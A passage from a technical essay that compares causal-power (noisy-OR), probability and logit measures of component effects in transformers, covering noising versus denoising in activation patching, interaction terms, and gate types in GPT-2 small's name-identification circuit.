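G is the change in −ln(1 − p), converted to bits, so under noisy-OR the strengths of separate causes add. A and B each have a strength of 1 bit, and restoring both gives log₂(0.90 / 0.225), or 2 bits. Power is 1 − 2^(−G), which increases with G, so the two measures always rank causes in the same order, but only G can be summed across causes. Good argued that, from reasonable starting points, the tendency of one event to cause another has only one meaning, up to an increasing transformation. By that standard, power and G are the same measure, while ΔP and the logit effect are different ones, because the two steps in the last row of the table above have equal power but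 differ in both ΔP and logits. How much this favours noisy-OR depends on whether one accepts Good's starting points for components of a network.

*Consilience in Causation* also notes that Cheng intended her formula for estimating causal strengths from observed frequencies, but that someone who knows a system's true transition probabilities can compute them exactly. A researcher who reads a probability off a softmax can also do this, at least for a single prompt. This removes sampling error, but the result still depends on all the assumptions in the derivation.

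### Independence, by failures or by odds

Novick and Cheng argue against the rule that the logit view relies on, that independent causes multiply the odds. Standard statistical tests for interaction between yes-or-no variables make the same assumption. To show the problem, they describe 90 individuals, 9 of whom show an effect with neither of two causes, 63 with one cause alone and 36 with the other alone. Noisy-OR predicts 72 cases with both. Measured by odds, this result looks like an interaction, because the stronger cause multiplies the odds by 21 when the weaker one is absent and by only 6 when it is present.

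Their converse example has 100 individuals in each condition. The effect occurs in 1 individual with neither cause and in 10 with either cause alone. If it occurs in 55 with both causes, the result satisfies the odds rule and a standard test finds no interaction, although noisy-OR predicts only 18.

In one experiment, 40 students chose which pattern of results matched their idea of two causes acting independently. Only one student chose the pattern that follows from the odds rule. But the example had a baseline of zero, where the logit is minus infinity and the odds rule predicts that the two causes together always succeed, even though separately they succeed in only 6 and 3 cases out of 9. A less extreme baseline would have been a fairer comparison.

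Clifford and Cheng ran a more detailed test in 2000, which Novick and Cheng report. Sixty participants saw the results of fictitious drug trials and estimated how many of 100 patients without headaches would get one if they took a certain pair of medicines. (The medicines had no effect singly.)

| Headaches without the pair | Headaches with the pair | ΔP | Power | Median estimate, per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
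| 0 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 12 of 36 | 30 of 36 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 0 of 36 | 27 of 36 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 75 |
| 18 of 36 | 36 of 36 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 100 |

The medians match power exactly. This is impressive, though the question practically defines power, since it asks what the pair would do to people who have no headache from any other cause. Both experiments test human judgement, so they support the claim that people think of independent causes as noisy-OR but don't show whether the components of a transformer combine that way. Those components add vectors to a shared stream, which is more relevant to that question than people's intuitions about medicine.

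Novick and Cheng extend the theory to causes that do not act independently. They treat the combination of A and B as a further cause with a strength of its own, its conjunctive power. Let p̃ be the probability that noisy-OR predicts from the separate powers, and p_AB the observed probability with both causes present. Then

conjunctive power to produce the effect = (p_AB − p̃) / (1 − p̃), if p_AB is at least p̃,

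conjunctive power to prevent it = (p̃ − p_AB) / p̃, if p_AB is at most p̃.

In the running example, p̃ is 0.775. If the observed joint probability is 0.93, the combination has a power of 0.69 to produce the right answer, and if it is 0.55, the combination has a power of 0.29 to prevent the right answer. The 0.69 would surprise someone who measures in logits, because two entirely separate contributions to the logit would also produce 0.93. We can treat the combination as a cause in its own right only if we already accept noisy-OR as the standard of independence.

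The conjunctive formulas improve on ΔP in cases of overdetermination, where either cause would suffice alone. Suppose the effect never occurs when A and B are both absent and always occurs when at least one is present. The ΔP of A is then 1 without B and 0 with it, and the difference of −1 makes A and B appear to work against each other. By Novick and Cheng's formulas, their conjunctive power to prevent the effect is 0. Their conjunctive power to produce it is undefined, because A and B each already produce the effect every time, which leaves no failures that the combination could turn into successes.

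### Causes that act through other causes

Cheng's theory concerns causes that act directly on an effect, but in a network an early head may act through later ones. Glymour's generalisation covers such cases. He shows that her equations describe noisy-OR gates for causes that produce an effect and noisy-AND gates for causes that prevent it, and that these gates can be connected in any graph without loops.

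In such a graph, a cause has a direct power, along its own arrow to the effect, and a total power, along all routes. Suppose C produces e directly with probability 0.3. C also produces D with probability 0.8, and D produces e with probability 0.5, so the route through D has a power of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The total power of C is the probability that at least one route succeeds, which is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.58. Subtracting the direct power from the total, as one does with effects in logits, would give 0.28 for the route through D instead of the correct 0.4.

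Glymour also explains why intervention is sometimes necessary. If D occurs only when C produces it, observation can't show what D does without C, because that case never arises. An experimenter can measure D's power by making D present while C is absent. Activation patching allows this for a late head that is normally active only when an earlier one is.

Total power can be misleading when some routes produce the effect and others prevent it. Suppose C produces the right answer directly with probability 0.5. Another component, H, always activates G, which produces the right answer with probability 0.6. But C also activates F, which always shuts G down. With H active, removing C therefore raises the probability of the right answer from 0.5 to 0.6. Yet Glymour's total power for C is 0.5, because he defines total power with all other independent causes absent. Without H, G is inactive whether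 or not C is present, so the route through F makes no difference.

An ablation of C would instead find an effect of −0.1, because it leaves H running. The compensation that Wang and colleagues saw when they knocked out the name mover heads could have this structure, if the name movers normally suppress the compensating heads. A researcher who reports a single causal power for such a component has to say which other components were active.

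### Near the floor, near the ceiling, and at it

The noisy-OR scale is −ln(1 − p), and the logit scale is ln p − ln(1 − p). When p is close to 1, ln p is close to 0 and the two scales nearly coincide. When p is close to 0, −ln(1 − p) is close to p itself, so noisy-OR is nearly the same as adding probabilities. With numbers:

| Neither cause | Either alone | Both, if probabilities add | Both, noisy-OR | Both, if logits add |
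|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.087 |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.04 (impossible) | 0.991 | 0.991 |

Noisy-OR therefore can't be distinguished from the logit rule in an experiment that stays near the top of the range, or from addition in one that stays near the bottom. The forms differ most clearly when patching takes the probability through the middle of the range, as in the running example. Low baselines are common. Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs gave the right name a probability of 0.03 or less, and at such a baseline the power of a helpful component nearly equals its ΔP.

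At a perfect ceiling, P(e | c absent) is 1 and power is undefined (0/0). ΔP is 0, which is easy to misread as evidence that the component does nothing. A softmax never gives a probability of exactly 1, so in principle power is always defined on a single prompt. But researchers often count right answers over many prompts, and the network may get them all right. Just below the ceiling, power is defined but unstable. If the network answers 990 of 1,000 prompts correctly without a component and 995 with it, the component's power is 0.5. Changing the 995 to 993 would lower power to 0.3, and changing it to 997 would raise it to 0.7.

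There is also a link to a score that researchers often use without any thought of Cheng's theory. Normalised recovery is the share of the gap between the corrupted and the clean run that a patch closes:

recovery = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted).

If the clean run assigns the right answer a probability of 1, the denominator is 1 − p_corrupted, and recovery equals the patched component's causal power. A researcher who reports recovery in probability on prompts this easy is therefore reporting causal power.

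On other prompts, recovery is larger than power by a factor of (1 − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted). If the clean probability in the running example is 0.775, restoring A recovers 0.45 / 0.675, or 67%, although its power is 0.5. B also recovers 67%, so their recoveries add up to 133% of the gap. For the Mary and John task, where the right name's average probability was only 49%, a corrupted probability of 0.03 would make recovery about twice as large as power. This factor does not change the ranking of components for a given prompt and corruption, but it can when researchers average over prompts, because prompts with a low clean probability get extra weight. Recovery in logit difference, which Zhang and Nanda used, does not reduce to causal power even when the clean run is perfect.

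### Strength and credit

ΔP is still the right measure for some purposes. Cheng and Novick (2005), in *Constraints and Nonconstraints in Causal Learning*, distinguish a cause's strength from its share of the credit for effects that have already occurred. If noisy-OR holds in the running example and both components are present, the right answer has probability 0.775. A produces it with probability 0.5, so A contributes to 0.5 / 0.775, or 65%, of the right answers, and so does B. These shares overlap because A and B sometimes both succeed. A alone is responsible for 0.225 / 0.775, or 29%, and the numerator is the ΔP of A with B present.

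Lawyers and epidemiologists use the same calculation. Glymour applies it to leukaemia deaths among children in southern Utah, some of whom had high exposure to fallout from nuclear tests. For a child who had high exposure and died of leukaemia, the probability that the exposure alone caused the death is about 0.38. A court deciding on compensation wants this probability rather than the chance that fallout would cause leukaemia in a child with no other risks.

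ΔP is also the right measure of how many correct answers a network would lose if A were removed and everything else stayed the same, but it is misleading as a measure of what A would do in other circumstances.

### Strengths between 0 and 1

Luhmann and Ahn criticized the theory in 2005. According to Cheng and Novick's reply, Luhmann and Ahn mainly argued that anyone who makes the theory's assumptions and also believes that every event has a sufficient cause should find only causal powers of 0 or 1. They took any value in between as a sign of incomplete knowledge. They also objected that the assumptions were unrealistic and that nobody had validated them individually.

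Cheng and Novick answer with an example about beetles. Suppose dried orange peel always repels beetles and no other fruit peel does, but a gardener hypothesizes that citrus peel repels them. She tests peel from three oranges, three lemons and three apples. Peel from three of the six citrus fruits works and peel from the apples doesn't, so the power of citrus peel is 0.5. The power is below 1 only because the gardener's category is broader than the true cause; nothing in the example is random, and none of the assumptions is false. Cheng and Novick regard the assumptions as working hypotheses, which people give up when they have evidence against them.

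The objection about determinism is serious for neural networks, because their logits on a given prompt are normally the same every time. The reply helps if a component's power describes its effect across a set of prompts. A head that supplies the right name on half of them and does nothing on the rest is like the citrus peel. The reply helps much less with a probability of 0.55 on a single prompt, because that number doesn't summarize a collection of successes and failures.

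Luhmann and Ahn also saw a contradiction in Cheng's later work. The original theory seemed to require people to withhold judgement if an assumption failed, but in 2000 she allowed them to estimate a contextual power instead, which holds only as long as the background stays the same. Cheng and Novick see no conflict, because people can aim to estimate a strength that holds in every context and still accept one that holds only in the current context. Both strengths have the same formula, which is also the formula for Judea Pearl's probability of sufficiency. Novick and Cheng say Pearl derived it from weaker assumptions.

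This defence seems reasonable for everyday predictions. It is less useful for comparing noising with denoising, because the background is what differs between those experiments. If the joint probability in the running example is 0.93, A has a contextual power of 0.5 without B and 0.85 with it. Both figures are correct, but neither measures A's strength independently of context.

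## The case for reporting interactions alongside single effects

A component with a causal power of 0.5 in one context and 0.85 in another has no single strength. The same is true of effects measured in probability or logits when they change with context. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose measuring that change and reporting it alongside the effect. They argue that noising has always mixed the two, so a number that researchers read as one component's effect also depends on activity in the rest of the network.

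### Noising, denoising and the difference between them

The definitions come from causal mediation analysis, the part of statistics that asks how much of a treatment's effect passes through some intermediate variable. In a patching experiment, the treatment is the change from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Part of its effect on the output passes through a component A, and the remainder goes around A. Write Y(both) for the output of the clean run, Y(neither) for the output of the corrupted run, Y(A only) for the corrupted run with A restored, and Y(rest only) for the clean run with A corrupted. Then

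PIE = Y(A only) − Y(neither),

NIE = Y(both) − Y(rest only),

INT = Y(both) − Y(A only) − Y(rest only) + Y(neither).

Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE) and noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE). The difference, NIE − PIE, is the interaction (INT) between A and everything that bypasses it.

In the running example, let B stand for everything that bypasses A, and suppose the joint probability is 0.775. The PIE of A is 0.55 − 0.10 = 0.45, its NIE is 0.775 − 0.55 = 0.225, and INT is −0.225. The sign of INT shows whether A matters more (positive) or less (negative) when the rest of the network is in its clean state.

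The term "natural indirect effect" (NIE) has two meanings. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (first published in 2001), defined it with the treatment held at its baseline, so Pearl's NIE is the PIE above. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who holds the treatment at its new value. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* distinguishes the two by calling them the "pure" and "total" natural indirect effects. When a patching experiment reports "the NIE", readers therefore have to check which prompt the network was running on.

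In medicine, such interactions can correspond to recognisable processes. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, compare two simplified cases. Acid reflux damages the oesophagus, and the damage can lead to cancer, but it heals if the reflux stops. The damage without the reflux would cause no cancer, so the PIE is 0 and the whole indirect effect is interaction. High radiation exposure damages the gonads permanently, and the damage causes infertility even after the exposure ends, so the whole indirect effect is PIE. A researcher who removed the interaction as a nuisance would lose the distinction between reversible and irreversible damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues likewise treat interactions in networks as informative.

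### A route around every component

The structure of transformers gives a reason to expect interactions. Each attention head adds its output to the residual stream without overwriting what is already there, and the other heads in the layer add theirs. Everything later in the network therefore receives a head's output together with information that bypassed that head. If a later step is nonlinear, the effect of the head's output can depend on that other information, and vice versa.

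Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, coined the term "recanting witness" for a variable that feeds both a route under study and a route around it. One of their examples is the AIDS drug AZT, which can cause pneumonia. Pneumonia affects survival both directly and through the antibiotics used to treat it. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia must then be as it is with AZT on the direct route and as it is without AZT on the route through antibiotics, so it resembles a witness who changes their story. Avin and colleagues prove that controlled experiments can't in general determine such an effect, although they can in linear models.

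Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the residual stream provides a path around every component of a transformer. This bypass makes an interaction possible, but whether one occurs depends on the later layers. The impossibility result matters less for a network than for a clinical trial. It arises because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without AZT, and Pearl notes that repeating a test on the same individual is rarely feasible. With a network, a researcher can run both prompts, store the activations and combine them in a third run, so patching computes the pure indirect effect (PIE) exactly.

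To express this, let δ_A be the change in A's output between the corrupted and the clean run, and δ_B the change in what bypasses A. Let Ψ be the function that turns the stream after A into the measured output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Aᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the matrix of Ψ's second derivatives, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs. This is an exact version of the cross term that attribution patching leaves out. INT is therefore 0 if either A or its bypass is the same under both prompts. It is also 0 if Ψ is additively separable, meaning that Ψ is the sum of one function of A's change and another function of the bypass's change. A linear Ψ is the simplest case.

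The formula also gives a bound:

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_A‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖.

The interaction can be large when prompts are far apart, but it isn't always. Two earlier heads, E and F, which act through a later head's attention, show the effect of curvature. The later head contributes 3.99 logits with both, 3.81 with either alone and 2.00 with neither, so the INT is 3.99 − 3.81 − 3.81 + 2.00 = −1.63 logits.

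### How far the two effects differ in practice

The bound predicts that NIE and PIE should agree when the two prompts produce similar activations. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked this by ranking attention heads by their mean NIE and by their mean PIE on several tasks. In GPT-2 small the rank correlation was highest, at 0.996, for subject–verb agreement, where the prompts differ in whether one word is singular or plural. It was 0.603 on a gender-bias task and 0.513 on the task about the year in which a war ended. On that last task it fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. (Vig and colleagues had found in 2020 that the two effects were nearly equal, using prompts that differed in one pronoun.)

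Agreement can be low even when the original and corrupted prompts have similar wording. The corrupted prompts about wars changed only the last two digits of the starting year to 01, but the correlation was about as low as for the Mary and John task with three new names. In the formula, agreement depends on how far the activations move and how curved the later computation is.

Rank correlation may also exaggerate the disagreement. Most heads have effects close to zero on any one task, and tiny differences can change their order. A model with more heads has more of these irrelevant ones, which could lower the correlation even if both methods picked out the same important heads.

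A more direct test moved the activations of six heads step by step from their clean to corrupted values on the Mary and John task. The size of INT grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as expected if the curvature stayed roughly constant. INT was negative for a name mover head and positive for a head that steers attention away from the repeated name.

In networks compiled from programs, by contrast, interactions are often negligible. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know the network's true circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 such programs from the InterpBench benchmark and found that INT was below 0.00001 for every component and input pair in 99 of them. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching had any effect. Tracr stores each program variable in its own direction of the residual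 stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of a component and its bypass usually add up. A circuit-finding method that assumes additivity could therefore do well on these programs but fail on a trained language model.

### Patterns among the heads for Mary and John

The most detailed results come from 1,000 prompt pairs for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, with three new names in each corrupted prompt. L9H9 stands for head 9 in layer 9. All effects are mean changes in logit difference, and the ranks are out of 144 heads.

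| Head | Role according to Wang and colleagues | PIE | NIE | INT | Rank by PIE | Rank by NIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | 2 | 142 |
| L8H6 | Steers attention away from the repeated name | −0.021 | 1.214 | 1.236 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repetition | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 | 19 | 2 |
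| L4H11 | Passes on information about the previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| L10H7 | Lowers the right name's logit | −1.614 | −1.249 | 0.365 | 144 | 144 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues distinguish three patterns. In the first, which they call backup compensation, name movers have a large PIE and a negative INT. Restoring one in an otherwise corrupted run helps a great deal, but removing it from the clean run does little harm because other heads do the same job. Heads that detect the repeated name have a PIE near zero and a positive INT, because what they detect matters only if later heads use it. Harmful heads such as L10H7 have a negative PIE and a positive INT, so they do less damage when the rest of the network is in its clean state.

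A researcher who kept the 26 heads with the highest NIE would leave out L9H6, and one who used PIE would leave out L8H6, the head with the highest NIE. The corrupted prompts partly explain why the detecting heads have low PIE. These prompts contain three different names, so there is no repetition to detect, and restoring a single detecting head gives the later heads little usable information. When the corrupted prompt swaps the two names instead, INT becomes small and the NIE ranking also misses the detecting heads. INT therefore depends on the pair of prompts as well as the head, which limits how well it describes the head's role.

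The patterns also fit some groups better than others. Wang and colleagues listed eight backup name movers, heads outside the other groups whose effect on the logit difference exceeded 2% after a joint knockout of the three name movers. Only five of the eight have a negative INT. More seriously, INT does not predict which of them respond to that knockout. L10H10 has an INT of −0.368, but the knockout changes its effect by only −0.015, with a margin of error of 0.016. L11H2 has an INT of 0.002, and its effect rises by 0.596. INT combines a head's interactions with everything that bypasses it, so a value near zero can hide a large interaction with one group of heads.

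Depth also affects INT. The three circuit heads in the last layer all have an INT within about 0.02 of zero, whatever their role. Only the last MLP, the final normalisation and a matrix multiplication follow them, so little remains that could produce curvature. This fits the argument from the residual stream that direct effects on the logits nearly add up. Because of this difference in depth, the two heads that lower the right name's logit, L10H7 and L11H10, have very different interactions (0.365 and 0.021) despite their similar roles.

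### From pairs to larger groups

INT compares one component with everything that bypasses it. When a researcher patches a whole set of components, there is also an interaction for every pair, triple and larger group within the set. Let L(S) be the loss in output from noising all the components in S. For two components, the interaction is the part of the joint loss that the single losses do not cover:

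x(A, B) = L(A, B) − L(A) − L(B).

In the running example this is 0.675 − 0.225 − 0.225 = 0.225. It is INT with the sign reversed, because it describes losses from the clean run, so two redundant components have a positive x. In general,

L(C) = Σ NIE(M) + Σ x(T),

where M runs over the components in C and T over all groups of two or more of them. Each x(T) is whatever remains of the loss from noising T after subtracting the single losses and the interactions of all smaller groups within T. A circuit of 26 heads has 67,108,837 such terms.

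Suppose we add a third component, identical to A and B, to the running example and combine all three by noisy-OR. The probability is then 0.10 with none of them, 0.55 with one, 0.775 with two and 0.8875 with all three. We can expand the total difference of 0.7875 starting from either no components or all three.

| Term | Gains, starting from the corrupted run | Losses, starting from the clean run |
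|---|---|---|
| Each single component (3) | 0.45 | 0.1125 |
| Each pair (3) | −0.225 | 0.1125 |
| The triple (1) | 0.1125 | 0.1125 |
| Total | 0.7875 | 0.7875 |

Both columns correctly describe the same network. If effects were measured on the scale −ln(1 − p), all the pair and triple terms would be zero. A long list of interactions can therefore result from an unsuitable scale as well as from a complicated mechanism.

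Shapley values, which come from game theory, reduce such a list to one number per component by dividing each interaction equally among the components that take part in it. In the left column, each component gets its own 0.45, half of each of its two pair terms and a third of the triple term, which gives 0.45 − 0.225 + 0.0375 = 0.2625. In the right column, it gets 0.1125 + 0.1125 + 0.0375, which is also 0.2625. Shapley values don't depend on which end the expansion starts from, and they always add up to the total. With two components, the Shapley value is the average of the denoising and noising effects, which is 0.3375 for A when the joint probability is 0.775.

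However, Shapley values don't show the interaction. Two components whose effects simply add, each raising the probability by 0.3375 in every context, would have the same values. If one treated everything outside L9H9 as a single second component, L9H9 would get 1.43 logits, halfway between the effects of 2.575 and 0.294 found in two experiments. That value divides credit fairly but predicts neither result. Exact Shapley values also require testing every subset of the components, though researchers can estimate them from a sample of subsets.

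Others keep the interactions and hope that only a few matter. *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to the words of a prompt. In "It is raining cats and dogs", the last four words together push the output towards "heavy rain", and the effect disappears if any one of them is missing. The paper measures the effect of such a group with the Harsanyi dividend, which is the expansion from the corrupted end with masked words in place of corrupted components. For groups in which any one word is enough, it uses a mirror-image measure with the same formula as x above. According to earlier theorems the paper cites, a well-trained network usually has only a few sizeable interactions under certain conditions.

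Even so, the list of interactions is not unique. A rule that succeeds if either of two words is present can be described as one "or" interaction, or as two single effects and a negative "and" interaction. Chen and colleagues searched for the sparsest mixture of both kinds in BERT, a 2018 language model, on a sentence from a sentiment task. Two searches from different starting points produced lists of the 100 strongest interactions that overlapped by only about 21%. To address this, they propose keeping the interactions shared by several networks trained for the same task. They measured the output in log-odds, so even their sparse lists depend on a choice of scale.

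In GPT-2 small, the measured interactions between pairs of components are often large enough to matter. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated early-layer MLPs on the task about wars. Removing MLP1 alone lowered the score by 0.374 and removing MLP2 alone lowered it by 0.517, but removing both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum, because the two MLPs partly do the same work. Removing MLP0 and MLP1 together lowered the score by 0.286 less than the sum of their separate effects, as one would expect if MLP1 relies on MLP0's output.

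On the Mary and John task, removing L5H5 alone loses 1.08 logits and removing L8H6 alone loses 1.21. Their interaction is −0.50, so removing both loses about 1.79 logits instead of 2.30. The interaction was negative for all 36 pairs of a head that steers attention away from the repeated name and one that supplies that head with information.

The largest reported interaction is between the circuit and the rest of the network. Ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 heads lowered it by 1.44. If these effects were additive, ablating all 144 heads would have lowered it by 6.19, but it fell by only 3.68. So with the circuit already ablated, ablating the other heads raised the logit difference by about 1.1.

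### Interactions that a change of scale removes

All these interactions are in logits, and an interaction on one scale can vanish on another. In the running example, A and B each raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.55. The interaction depends on both the joint probability and the scale:

| Joint probability | INT in probability | INT in logits | INT in −ln(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | −0.07 | 0 | 1.18 |
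| 0.775 | −0.225 | −1.36 | 0 |
| 0.55 | −0.45 | −2.40 | −0.69 |
| 0.40 | −0.60 | −3.00 | −0.98 |

With a joint probability of 0.775, a researcher who measures in logits will report strong redundancy, while one who uses the noisy-OR scale will report two independent causes. With 0.93, the interaction between A and B is negative in probability but positive on the noisy-OR scale. A value such as "INT is −1.36" therefore describes the network only when the scale is given.

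The curvature formula explains where the extra interaction comes from. If a researcher reports g(Ψ) instead of Ψ, the matrix of second derivatives becomes

g′ ∇²Ψ + g″ ∇Ψ ∇Ψᵀ.

The left-hand term is the curvature of the network's own computation, multiplied by g′. The other term comes from the curvature of g and equals g″ times the local effect of A times the local effect of B. It therefore tends to be large when A and B both have sizeable individual effects, which is when researchers are most likely to be interested in them.

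An increasing scale preserves the order of the four outputs, however, so it can't remove every interaction. According to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, which draws on measurement theory, some increasing scale will remove any interaction in which the lines of the usual interaction graph do not cross. If the lines cross, no such scale exists. In the running example, for any joint probability above 0.55, some increasing scale makes A and B additive. At 0.40, no increasing scale does, because A raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.55 when B is absent but lowers it from 0.55 to 0.40 when B is present. The effect of A has opposite signs in the two contexts on every increasing scale, so it can't be constant.

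The case of 0.55 is on the boundary, because A has an effect without B and none with B. No strictly increasing change of scale can turn a zero effect into a nonzero one or the reverse, so this interaction is not removable either, even though the effect of A does not change sign.

Looking at more than a single pair also narrows the choice of scale, because a useful scale should work for many components at once. *The geometry of G × E*, a study of how genes and environments combine, proves that if effects are additive on some scale, a convex rescaling (one that gets steadily steeper) can only create interactions in one direction relative to the main effects, so interactions in both directions must have another origin. The early MLPs in GPT-2 small show both directions, so if each of them helps when tested alone, as MLP1 and MLP2 do, no convex rescaling will make them all additive. The change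 from logits to −ln(1 − p) is convex, but the change from logits to probability is not, because it is convex below a probability of 0.5 and concave above it.

Researchers who test combinations of drugs have the same problem. *A shape-constrained regression and wild bootstrap framework for reproducible drug synergy testing* recommends the logit scale as the default for the share of cells that survive, and advises reporting results on two or more scales when the right one is unclear. For patching, reporting the four outputs themselves would be even better. This takes one more patched run per component than noising alone, and lets anyone compute INT on whatever scale they prefer.

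### Effects that reverse sign

If removable interactions are partly a matter of convention, the best evidence for the interaction view is effects that reverse or disappear. The effects of several heads on the Mary and John task seem to reverse. Ablating L11H2 in the clean run raises the logit difference by 0.36, so its effect is −0.36, but its effect is +0.24 after the three name movers are removed. The effect of L10H7 goes from −1.25 to +0.27 when other heads in the circuit are removed. The effect of the 118 heads outside the circuit goes from +1.44 to about −1.1.

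These are averages over 1,000 prompt pairs, which makes them weaker evidence than they appear. The argument about increasing scales applies to the outputs for one prompt, and an average effect can change sign with the scale even without any interaction. Suppose a component lowers the logit difference from 6 to 4 on one prompt and raises it from −0.5 to 0.5 on another. Its average effect is −0.5 in logits. If the two names are the only possible answers, its average effect in probability is +0.11, because the large drop occurred where the probability was already close to 1. A reversal between two averages could therefore exist on one scale and not on another. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* describes a similar problem in genetics, where outliers can undo interactions that would otherwise show up on every scale. The effects also vary widely between prompts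 here, with the standard deviation of the PIE exceeding its mean for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads.

For L9H6 the published figures do support a reversal on individual prompts. Its mean PIE is +1.085 and its mean NIE is −0.473. The confidence intervals imply standard deviations of about 0.94 and 0.47 across prompt pairs. Cantelli's inequality limits how often any quantity can fall on the other side of zero from its mean, given its standard deviation. Here the PIE can be zero or negative on at most about 43% of the pairs, and the NIE can be zero or positive on at most about 50%. On at least 6% of the pairs, then, L9H6 must help the right name when the rest of the network is corrupted and hurt it when the rest is clean. If the effects were roughly normally distributed, the share would be above 70%. No increasing rescaling of the logit difference can remove this interaction. (The right name's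 probability among all 50,000 tokens is not such a rescaling, because it also depends on the other tokens' logits.)

The heads that detect the repeated name provide further evidence, since their effects nearly disappear in one context. L4H11 has a mean PIE of 0.001 with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so restoring it in a corrupted run does almost nothing on nearly every prompt. Removing it from the clean run lowers the output by 0.451 logits on average. A scale that made these effects equal would have to be hundreds of times as steep at the corrupted outputs as at the clean ones.

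L9H9 has the largest interaction, and it may well be removable, because the head's mean effect is positive in both contexts. But none of the scales considered so far would remove it. A rough calculation can use the average clean logit difference of 3.56 that Wang and colleagues reported and assume a difference of 0 for a corrupted prompt that contains neither name. On the noisy-OR scale, L9H9's effects of 2.575 and 0.294 logits become 1.96 and 0.28, which is still a ratio of seven to one. On the probability scale, the ratio is larger than in logits.

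There is also some evidence from individual prompts that the effect of the heads outside the circuit can reverse when the circuit is removed. On 860 of the 1,000 pairs, ablating all 144 heads did less harm than ablating only the 26 in the circuit, so removing the other 118 helped once the circuit was gone. Removing those 118 from the intact network caused an average loss of 1.44 logits, so it probably did harm on more than 140 pairs. If so, the two groups of pairs must overlap, and the effect reverses on the pairs they share.

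## How components combine in trained networks

Effects that reverse, like L9H6's, show that some components can't be additive on any increasing scale, but not how most components combine. If components mostly add to the logits independently, differences in logits are a sensible measure of strength. If they mostly substitute for one another, noisy-OR might describe them, and if they mostly require one another, the effects of individual components mean little without the interactions. Researchers have reported all of these arrangements in trained networks, sometimes within one circuit, but how much of each they find depends partly on their methods.

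### Inputs that need each other and inputs that replace each other

Heimersheim and Nanda compare noising and denoising using AND and OR circuits. In both, a component C receives input from A and B. C needs both inputs to activate in an AND circuit, but only one in an OR circuit. Suppose that C, once active, raises the probability of the right answer from 0.10 to 0.55. The last row repeats the running example's case in which effects add in logits.

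| Circuit | Neither | A or B alone | Both | Denoising A | Noising A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 |
| OR | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Effects add in logits | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

Noising finds both inputs of the AND gate but neither input of the OR gate, and denoising does the reverse. Both methods find C, and both also find A and B when the effects of A and B add in the logits.

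At C, the OR circuit is a noisy-OR in which A and B each have a power of 1, meaning that either cause always succeeds. At the answer, each has a power of 0.5, and noisy-OR would predict a joint probability of 0.775, but the actual probability is 0.55. So a combination rule can hold at one point in a network and fail at its output.

AND structures often arise when one component reads another's output. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a network that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. If the corrupted prompts are random words, noising finds the neuron, the head and the encodings of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean output already reflects what the earlier components did. Denoising can therefore find a sufficient component without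 showing which earlier components it relies on.

### Sorting the connections of GPT-2 small

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference between noising and denoising to classify a network's edges, the connections that each carry a sender's output to a receiver. Replacing the activation on one edge changes what that receiver gets, while all other components still receive the sender's original output.

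In their scheme, several senders A₁, A₂, … and a receiver B form an AND gate if B needs all of them, an OR gate if any one is enough, and an ADDER gate if B = A₁ + A₂ + …. To test circuit-finding methods on known gates, Chen and colleagues built a one-layer transformer with two heads. Both heads output 1, except in the ADDER gate, where one outputs 1.5. The receiver applies a function to their sum x:

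| Gate | Receiver's function | Neither head | One head | Both heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | max(0, x) | 0 | 1 or 1.5 | 2.5 |

The heads' outputs add up in all three cases. Only the function applied to the sum determines the gate, so the additive residual stream doesn't favour any of them. Attribution patching misses the OR gate entirely because the receiver is saturated when both heads are active.

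Chen and colleagues sort the edges of a real network by running a circuit-finding method once with noising and once with denoising. They label edges that only noising finds as AND, edges that only denoising finds as OR, and edges that both find as ADDER. They checked the labels on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small by removing either one or two edges into the same receiver and recording the change in KL divergence, with 30 repetitions per receiver. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little damage. Removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one.

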